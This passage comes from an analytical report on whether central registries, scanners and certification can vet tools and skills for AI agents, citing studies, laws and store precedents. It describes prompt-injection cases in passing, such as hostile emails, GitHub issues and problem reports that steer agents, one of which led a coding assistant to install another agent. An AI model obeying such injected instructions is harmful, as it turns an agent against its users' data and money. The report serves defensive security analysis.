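| 3 | Penetration test and a signature from a trusted authority | Possibly nothing more, if the testers looked only for flaws that an outsider could exploit |

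A higher certification level is therefore not automatically better at finding a dishonest publisher. The result also depends on which version was reviewed. An honest reviewer could have certified version 1.0.15 at any level, because it worked properly, but the certificate would have been misleading if it had also covered 1.0.16. Each update needs a new review, or at least a check that nothing important has changed.

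SOCRadar also suggests an "OpenMCP Consortium", a list of trusted signers, and a shared feed of dangerous tools. It doesn't specify a pass mark for any certification level, so two certifiers could apply very different standards under the same label.

Certifying tools may not be enough either. Bhatt and colleagues note that if a separate program decides which tool calls to allow, someone also has to certify that the MCP clients and servers obey it. The Plugin4Shell flaw, for example, let attackers get around an agent's own hash check.

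### Law and official guidance

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is the law most likely to apply to tool publishers. As adopted in 2024, it requires manufacturers of software sold in the EU to design it securely, fix vulnerabilities and keep a software bill of materials. They must report actively exploited vulnerabilities from September 2026, and most other duties start in December 2027. A company that sells a local MCP server would probably count as a manufacturer. The Act wouldn't cover volunteers who publish a free server outside any commercial activity, and it may not cover purely online services. Most manufacturers can assess their own products, so the Act doesn't generally require an independent certificate.

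Other official documents are voluntary. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is joint guidance from six cyber security agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies recommend keeping a trusted registry of third-party components and restricting agents to approved tools and versions that are regularly verified as secure. They also recommend standard tool descriptions without persuasive language, which makes agents more likely to choose a tool. But they don't specify who should verify a tool or what checks it should have to pass.

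They also advise using agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data. The office manager's agent has access to the company's bank account, so using it would go against this advice no matter how well its tools were certified.

The NSA recommends that organisations with a process for auditing code apply its strictest version to MCP servers. It also recommends running servers locally when they process private data, to reduce the risk of leaks.

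The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on standards, mostly for agents rather than their tools. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* describes a program that supports industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on agent security and identity. NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* announced a request for evidence on threats, including indirect prompt injection, to inform future voluntary guidelines.

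*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from February, drew more than 600 responses. These helped shape the ten principles that NIST published in October in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity and only minimal, temporary and revocable access. A separate system should control what the agent may do, regardless of what the agent tries. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten principles, and it has yet to publish a practical guide. The principles could limit the harm from a malicious tool, but they don't create a certificate for tools.

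The same month, NIST, the NSA and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued guidance on incidents during AI training and testing. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) uses "super intelligence", the US government's new term for AI. Its ten practices are voluntary. Its definition of an incident covers only actions that neither the operator nor an attacker directed, so it excludes cases where an agent obeys a hostile email.

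### Payment, liability and revocation

SOCRadar's proposal leaves open who would pay for certification. If publishers pay, certifiers depend financially on the publishers they judge, and a volunteer may not be able to afford a penetration test for every release. If the companies that use the tools pay, they have more reason to want a strict review. But anyone can rely on a public certificate, so each company may wait for another to pay. An AI company can also pay for reviews of the tools in its own directory, though it has an interest in offering many of them.

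The proposal doesn't assign liability for a wrong certificate either. Liability would probably depend on what the certifier had promised. A certificate stating that a scan found no known malware on a certain date could be accurate even if the tool was malicious. A promise that the tool was safe would be more useful, but making it would be a large risk for the certifier, especially for a remote server whose code can change the next day. The joint guidance advises organisations to define legal accountability for their agents in their own policies. Such a policy can settle who is responsible inside a company, but it can't make an outside certifier pay for a loss.

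A certifier also needs a way to withdraw a certificate. In the version of ETDI that uses OAuth, an identity provider vouches for each tool and can revoke its credentials. Metere leaves revocation of individual server statements for future work. Without it, an operator can either remove the signer's key from the host's trusted list or wait for the key to expire. The software locks that list after it starts, so removing a key presumably requires a restart. Removal would also make the host reject every other server that relies on the key, including legitimate ones.

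Revoking a certificate has no effect on an installed tool unless the host checks for revocations, just as deleting postmark-mcp from npm left the installed copies in place. A host could check before every run, but it would need a rule for when it can't reach the revocation service. If it refuses to run the tool, an outage at the certifier could stop people's work. If it runs the tool anyway, an attacker who can block the connection can keep a revoked tool in use.

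## Can central review keep up, and what does it miss?

If 1,000 organisations each use 50 tools and check every one themselves, they carry out 50,000 reviews. If they all choose from the same 2,000 tools, 48,000 of those reviews repeat someone else's work. A registry could review each tool once and spend 25 times as long on it for the same total effort. It could also employ specialists, which most small companies can't.

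A registry also receives reports from all its users, which can help it stop attacks. Attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to language models, on PyPI, the main registry for Python packages. According to PyPI's incident report (2026), the first user report arrived 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, and PyPI quarantined the package 1 hour and 12 minutes after that. Thirteen reports were enough to protect everyone who would have installed it later, but the malicious versions had already been downloaded more than 119,000 times.

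Some registries can also disable copies that people have already installed. *Did I Vet You Before?* (Moreno, Vallina-Rodriguez and Tapiador, 2024) explains that Chrome uses labels from Google's extension store to disable malware in users' browsers. If agents had done the same for tools, a registry could have disabled the installed copies of postmark-mcp.

This is a strong case, but it rests on four assumptions: reviewers can recognise a bad tool, the tool doesn't change after review, tools that are safe separately are also safe together, and the attack is in the tool, where a reviewer can find it.

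### Can reviewers recognise a bad tool?

In *Rethinking MCP Security*, Chen, An and colleagues (2026) collected 64,611 different MCP servers and got more than 37,000 of them running. They used AI agents to install each server from its public source code, diagnose errors and repair the set-up. Existing security scanners rated 96.89% of servers as risky, so a registry that rejected every flagged server would exclude almost all of them. When the researchers checked a sample of the alerts by hand, fewer than half were correct, and different scanners often gave conflicting results.

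Even a much better scanner would produce mostly false alarms if malicious tools are rare. Suppose that 1% of tools are malicious, and that a scanner flags 90% of those and 10% of harmless tools. The share of alerts that are correct is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.9}{0.01 \times 0.9 + 0.99 \times 0.1} \approx 8.3\%.$$

Out of 10,000 tools, the scanner flags 90 malicious ones and 990 harmless ones. It also misses 10 malicious tools, which then look as though they have passed a security check.

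The real share of malicious tools may be lower than 1%. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 98,380 agent skills from two community registries. The researchers used pattern matching and a language model to pick out 4,287 candidates, then ran each one in a sandbox containing fake passwords, where 762 did something suspicious. Two researchers examined those 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the total. At that rate, only 1.4% of the example scanner's alerts would be correct. Liu and colleagues calculate that at most 1.1% of Cisco's Skill Scanner alerts on their collection were correct.

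However, 157 is a minimum. The sandbox stopped each skill after 60 seconds, so it would miss one that waits for a certain date or runs only on a company's live systems. The researchers read 413 of the candidates they hadn't confirmed and classed 93.2% of them as dormant malware. If that holds for the rest, about 4% of all the skills are malicious, and about 28% of the example scanner's alerts would be correct.

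Real scanners often perform much worse than the one in the example. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) and *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) both tested scanners on labelled collections of skills. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) introduced one of those scanners, SkillFortify, and the results it reported came from the scanner's own developer.

| Scanner | Test | Malicious skills flagged | Harmless skills flagged |
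|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | *The Devil Wears Markdown* | 91% | 55% |
| Cisco with a small language model | *The Devil Wears Markdown* | 85% | 67% |
| Cisco | *MaliciousSkillBench* | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| SkillFortify | Its developer's test | 92.6% | 0% |
| SkillFortify | *MaliciousSkillBench* | 25.3% | 49.9% |

The two tests used different settings for Cisco's scanner and different collections. Still, a registry choosing a scanner from either result alone would be badly misled. SkillFortify's perfect record on harmless skills came from 270 examples generated to contain nothing malicious. Its developer acknowledges that real skills would be a harder test because many legitimately run commands and use the network.

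Scanners also miss attacks they weren't built to find. For *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025), researchers generated 120 malicious servers, ten for each of 12 types of attack. Invariant Labs' mcp-scan detected four of the servers, all of which had poisoned tool descriptions.

Using several scanners helps only if someone can interpret their disagreements. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared three scanners on 67,453 skills from ClawHub. All three flagged the same skill in 0.69% of cases, and 81.9% of the flagged skills had an alert from only one scanner. The scanners disagree partly because they look for different things. VirusTotal checks files against dozens of antivirus products, while NVIDIA's SkillSpector assesses what the instructions would lead an agent to do. Of the 206 skills that ClawHub's final verdict called malicious, VirusTotal flagged 150 and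 SkillSpector flagged 14. But a language model produced those verdicts with the scanners' results as input, so they aren't an independent test of which scanner was right.

### Could AI do the reviewing?

A language model can use context that a simple scanner does not. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) took skills that two automated checks had both flagged and used a language model to compare each one with the GitHub project it came from. A skill that handles passwords may look alarming on its own but make sense in a project for managing servers. Of 2,887 flagged cases, only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious. The analysis cost about one cent per case, so cost alone shouldn't stop a registry from repeating it regularly.

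That result probably makes the skills look safer than they are. The model read at most three code files from each project, and only 100 lines of each file, to limit costs, so it could easily miss malicious code elsewhere. An attacker can also write a convincing project to go with a malicious skill. Two researchers checked 18 of the flagged projects by hand and found them all harmless, but with a sample this small, up to about 15% of the flagged projects could still be malicious.

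Liu and colleagues thought most of their unconfirmed candidates were dormant malware, whereas Holzbauer and colleagues judged nearly all of theirs harmless. The candidates came from different marketplaces and different checks, which may explain some of the gap. But the gap is so large that the two teams may also have disagreed about what a malicious skill looks like. A registry that uses AI reviewers would have to decide what counts as malicious before it could measure how well the reviewers work.

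*Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) describes a method that picks out suspicious passages for a language model to judge. It found 109 of 131 confirmed malicious skills (83%), compared with 81 for a model that read everything. The 131 include only skills that at least one of the two methods found, so the 83% detection rate doesn't account for any that both missed.

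AI reviewers also raise false alarms. In Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All*, an agent running on Google's Gemini examined about 19,000 MCP servers and reported 17,558 vulnerabilities. A second agent running on the same model removed obvious mistakes, which left just over 15,000. The researchers gave a random 2,287 of these to an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, which accepted 438, or 19%. The reported vulnerabilities were accidental flaws rather than malicious code. Haiku 4.5 is also a small model from 2025, and a stronger one might accept more or fewer of Gemini's findings.

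AI can already read far more code than people can, and better models will probably make its reviews more accurate. AI review seems most useful for deciding which tools a person should examine closely. It is less reliable as the only check, because a publisher who can use the same reviewer can keep changing a malicious tool until it passes. Nasr and colleagues used this kind of repeated revision to break defences that had done well against fixed attacks.

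### How long does a verdict last?

An accurate review may be out of date by the time someone installs the tool. *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts* (Schipper, 2026) describes an index of 74,101 servers that together released an average of 3,657 new versions a day in the month before 6 September. Spending 15 minutes reviewing each release would take 914 hours a day, or about 114 people working eight hours every day. PyPI has one full-time safety engineer, helped by volunteers and outside reporters, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook. Automatic checks can't always keep up either. In Schipper's index, 20,417 servers had stale security grades.

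Each server can also have many past versions. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) found 9,273 across 515 servers, an average of 18 each.

A registry can reduce its review work by checking only what has changed. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the official MCP Registry for 89 days as it grew from 3,510 servers to 18,966. About 11.9% of entries changed within 30 days, and the most active 5% of servers accounted for 61% of all changes. However, when Bharti used past changes to choose 5% of servers to recheck, this caught only about 20% of later description changes on servers already in the registry. Most of these servers had never changed their description before, so they had no history to rank them by. In addition, about half of all description changes were on newly added servers.

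Bharti recommends storing a hash of each description, rechecking the description whenever its hash changes, and occasionally checking the whole registry. In the last 30 days of the study, descriptions changed about 39 times a day, which a program can easily handle. But these descriptions are summaries of at most 100 characters, separate from the code and from the tool descriptions that the model reads. Checking the summaries is much easier than doing a security review.

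Remote servers are harder to review because their operators can change the code without touching anything in the registry. Amazon's store for its Alexa voice assistant has the same problem, since its add-ons, called skills, can run on the developer's own server. Lentzsch, Shah and colleagues, in *Hey Alexa, is this Skill Safe?*, found that developers had to repeat certification if they changed a skill's voice commands but not if they changed its server code. The researchers published their own skill, then changed its code to ask for information that had never come up during certification. *When It's Not Worth the Paper It's Written On* (2022) argues that such changes make certification effectively voluntary.

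Even code that runs on the user's own machine can fetch instructions after review. QuickLens, a Chrome extension with 7,000 users, changed owners on 1 February 2026 and released a malicious update 16 days later. According to The Hacker News' *Chrome Extension Turns Malicious After Ownership Transfer* (2026), the update contacted a server every five minutes for code to run, so the malicious code never appeared in the extension's files. A badge from the store can make such attacks more effective. Google had featured and verified the extension Clean Master, and its publisher used the resulting trust to send out malicious updates years later (The Hacker News, 2025).

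A listing can also lead to the wrong code if the registry doesn't store the code. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills whose marketplace listings pointed to seven abandoned GitHub projects. An attacker could have registered the old account names and put new code at the same addresses. A registry can prevent this by giving users its own copy of the code it reviewed. This works for skills and local servers but not for remote servers.

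### Safe tools in unsafe combinations

A leak path can run through several tools that each pass review. Checking every pair of tools quickly becomes impractical, because $n$ tools make $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. The 15,465 listings in OX's survey would make about 120 million pairs even if each listing were a single tool, and a server usually offers several. Schipper's index contains 496,883 individual tools, which make about 123 billion pairs. Checking every pair would still miss some leaks, because some need three tools.

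Fortunately, nobody has to review the pairs. A registry could label each tool once with the roles it can fill: bringing in untrusted content ($U$), reading private data ($P$) or sending data out ($E$). If $R(t)$ is the set of roles for tool $t$, the user's software can refuse any set of tools $T$ for which

$$\bigcup_{t \in T} R(t) = \{U, P, E\}.$$

The registry then needs 15,465 sets of labels instead of 120 million reviews. The user's software applies the rule when someone connects a tool, and can do so even for combinations nobody has tried. Stopping attacks that spend money or delete files requires another label, for tools that can change things, and a rule that such tools need approval once the agent has read untrusted content.

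This is a good answer to the problem of numbers, but only if the labels are right. A malicious publisher has a reason to leave some out, and an honest one may not realise that a tool for fetching web pages can also send data. If the registry assigns labels automatically, its program may have little information beyond the tool's description. Schipper's detector searches tool listings for signs of powerful permissions and finds none on 82% of the servers whose tools it has recorded. Schipper warns that this means only that the detector found no keywords, not that those servers are safe. User software would allow many dangerous combinations if it treated a missing label as harmless, and would block many harmless ones if it treated every unlabelled tool as filling all three roles.

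More detailed labels aren't necessarily better. An earlier study, discussed in *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026), classified 177,436 tools by the kind of work they do, but used only broad categories because the finer ones were less reliable. Three or four security roles may be easier to assign than hundreds of occupations, but the risk of error is similar.

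General-purpose tools fit the scheme badly. A command line can fill all three roles by itself, and so can a browser logged in to the user's accounts. The rule would forbid both, so almost nobody with a coding agent would leave the rule on. Labels can also depend on how the tool is set up. A file reader can reach private data if it has access to an office manager's home folder, but not if it can open only a folder of public brochures, and only the manager's company knows which folder it can open.

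Automatic rules that flag risky combinations of skills also produce false alarms. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026), which describes a library of skills for research agents, reports 449 automated findings about groups of skills. Many came from coincidences in how the skills were structured, and one flagged nearly every skill that reads data as part of a possible leak. Labels would probably work better as warnings for most users, and as strict rules for a company with a few specialised agents.

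### Hostile text from an approved tool

The methods above inspect tools, so they can't stop an approved mail server from delivering an email that contains malicious instructions, or GitHub's official server from returning an issue that contains them. More time, better scanners or stricter certification wouldn't change that, because the attacker can write those instructions after the review.

The theft from Grok's wallet involved no malicious tool. In the Cline case, central review would not have stopped a hostile problem report from reaching the sorting agent, but a registry that scanned new releases might have detected that a coding assistant had begun installing another agent.

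A registry can still contribute indirectly, because the label $U$ tells the user's software when to restrict what the agent does next.

### What happened in other software stores

Browser extensions are a useful precedent because, like agent tools, they come from many small publishers and can read private data. Moreno and colleagues followed 366,617 extensions in the Chrome Web Store from 2020 to 2024. Central enforcement had a large effect, as Google had taken down about 41% of them for breaking its rules by the end of that period.

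Google's review was also slow, and malware had a median lifetime of 282 days. Of all the extensions that Google took down, including spam, 13% were gone within a month and 59% lasted more than a year. The researchers estimate that 86% of the rule-breaking extensions closely resembled ones Google had already dealt with. Their similarity detector was right about 83% of the time in a test, so the exact figure is uncertain, but comparing new submissions with old takedowns would probably have caught many of these extensions.

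Publishers can also deliberately evade review. For *A Study on Malicious Browser Extensions in 2025* (2025), researchers submitted harmful extensions to two stores. Chrome's store stopped one that recorded keystrokes and another that read browsing history, but Mozilla's accepted both when they were disguised as useful tools. Both stores accepted a third, hidden in a tool for staying focused. In a separate test, researchers submitted 234 Alexa skills that deliberately broke Amazon's rules. Amazon certified 193 at the first attempt and the other 41 after resubmission, according to VPA Sec Lab's *Experiment Results*. The skills broke content and privacy rules but contained no malware, so the test doesn't measure how well Amazon detects malicious code.

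PyPI's record looks much better. PyPI (2025) reported that it handled 66% of malware reports within four hours in 2025 and 92% within a day. But PyPI starts counting when a report arrives, so its figures exclude malware that nobody reports, while Moreno and colleagues start when the extension is published. The comparison suggests that central registries are much better at responding to a known threat than at finding one.

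Removing a listing also doesn't always end the threat. In January 2026, the security company LayerX found 17 malicious extensions with more than 840,000 downloads, some of which had been in official stores since 2020. The stores removed them, but users still had to uninstall their own copies, according to TechRadar's *More malicious browser extensions uncovered*. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which more than 72% of malicious PyPI packages remained on mirror sites after discovery.

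On phones, the operating system also protects users by confining each app and asking them before it can reach things like the camera or contacts, so a mistake in app store review tends to do less damage. Agent skills usually run with all of the user's access, so a registry for them would need more accurate review to offer the same protection.

### The costs of a gatekeeper

Slow review can delay security fixes as well as malicious updates. Developers interviewed for *Voice App Developer Experiences with Alexa and Google Assistant* (2023) described waiting from a day to several weeks for Alexa certification. They also found the process inconsistent. Some professional developers believed that popular skills faced stricter checks than obscure ones. That would make sense for a busy reviewer, but it would leave an easy route for an attacker with a new skill.

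A company can handle a few weeks' delay and a formal identity check more easily than a volunteer can. If agents accept only registered tools, many small publishers could lose their users. Only about a quarter of the servers in Schipper's index (18,946 of 74,101) were associated with the official registry. If agents also accept unregistered tools, central review doesn't cover the other three-quarters. Those servers are also difficult to find, and *Exposed by Design* had to search 11 kinds of sources, including code sites, tool directories and internet scans.

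The people who run a registry may also have a stake in the outcome of its reviews. An AI company that runs one wants a large directory, but if it sells its own tools, it also has a reason to be strict with competitors. Research on registries can involve similar conflicts. Koc and colleagues work for the foundation behind ClawHub and for NVIDIA, which makes one of the scanners they compared, although they do report how little the scanners agreed.

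Relying on one reviewer also means that everyone shares its mistakes. If 20 organisations each independently had a 20% chance of spotting a malicious tool, the chance that at least one would spot it is $1 - 0.8^{20}$, or about 99%. The repeated reviews in the original argument for a registry therefore have some value, provided the organisations share what they find. In practice, many would use the same scanners and miss the same attacks. But a single registry has the same weakness, and an attacker who takes control of it could mark a malicious tool as safe for all its users.

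A federated system could keep some benefits of both approaches. Several registries would make their own decisions but share malware reports and signed verdicts. Other registries can already copy listings from the official MCP Registry and add their own checks. A company could require two independent reviewers to approve a payment tool but only one to approve a calculator. A publisher unfairly rejected by one registry could apply to another. But dishonest publishers could look for the most lenient reviewer, so companies would have to choose carefully which verdicts to accept. A takedown would also have to reach every registry that had copied the listing.

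Registries could reduce the delays by reserving close human review for the tools that could do the most harm. On Skills.sh, one of the marketplaces that Holzbauer and colleagues studied, only 755 of 62,219 skills had more than 1,000 installations. A small team could examine those in depth, along with any less popular tools that can make payments or read mail, and leave most of the rest to automatic checks. An attacker could then target an obscure tool that one valuable company uses, so that company would still need to do its own review of the tool.
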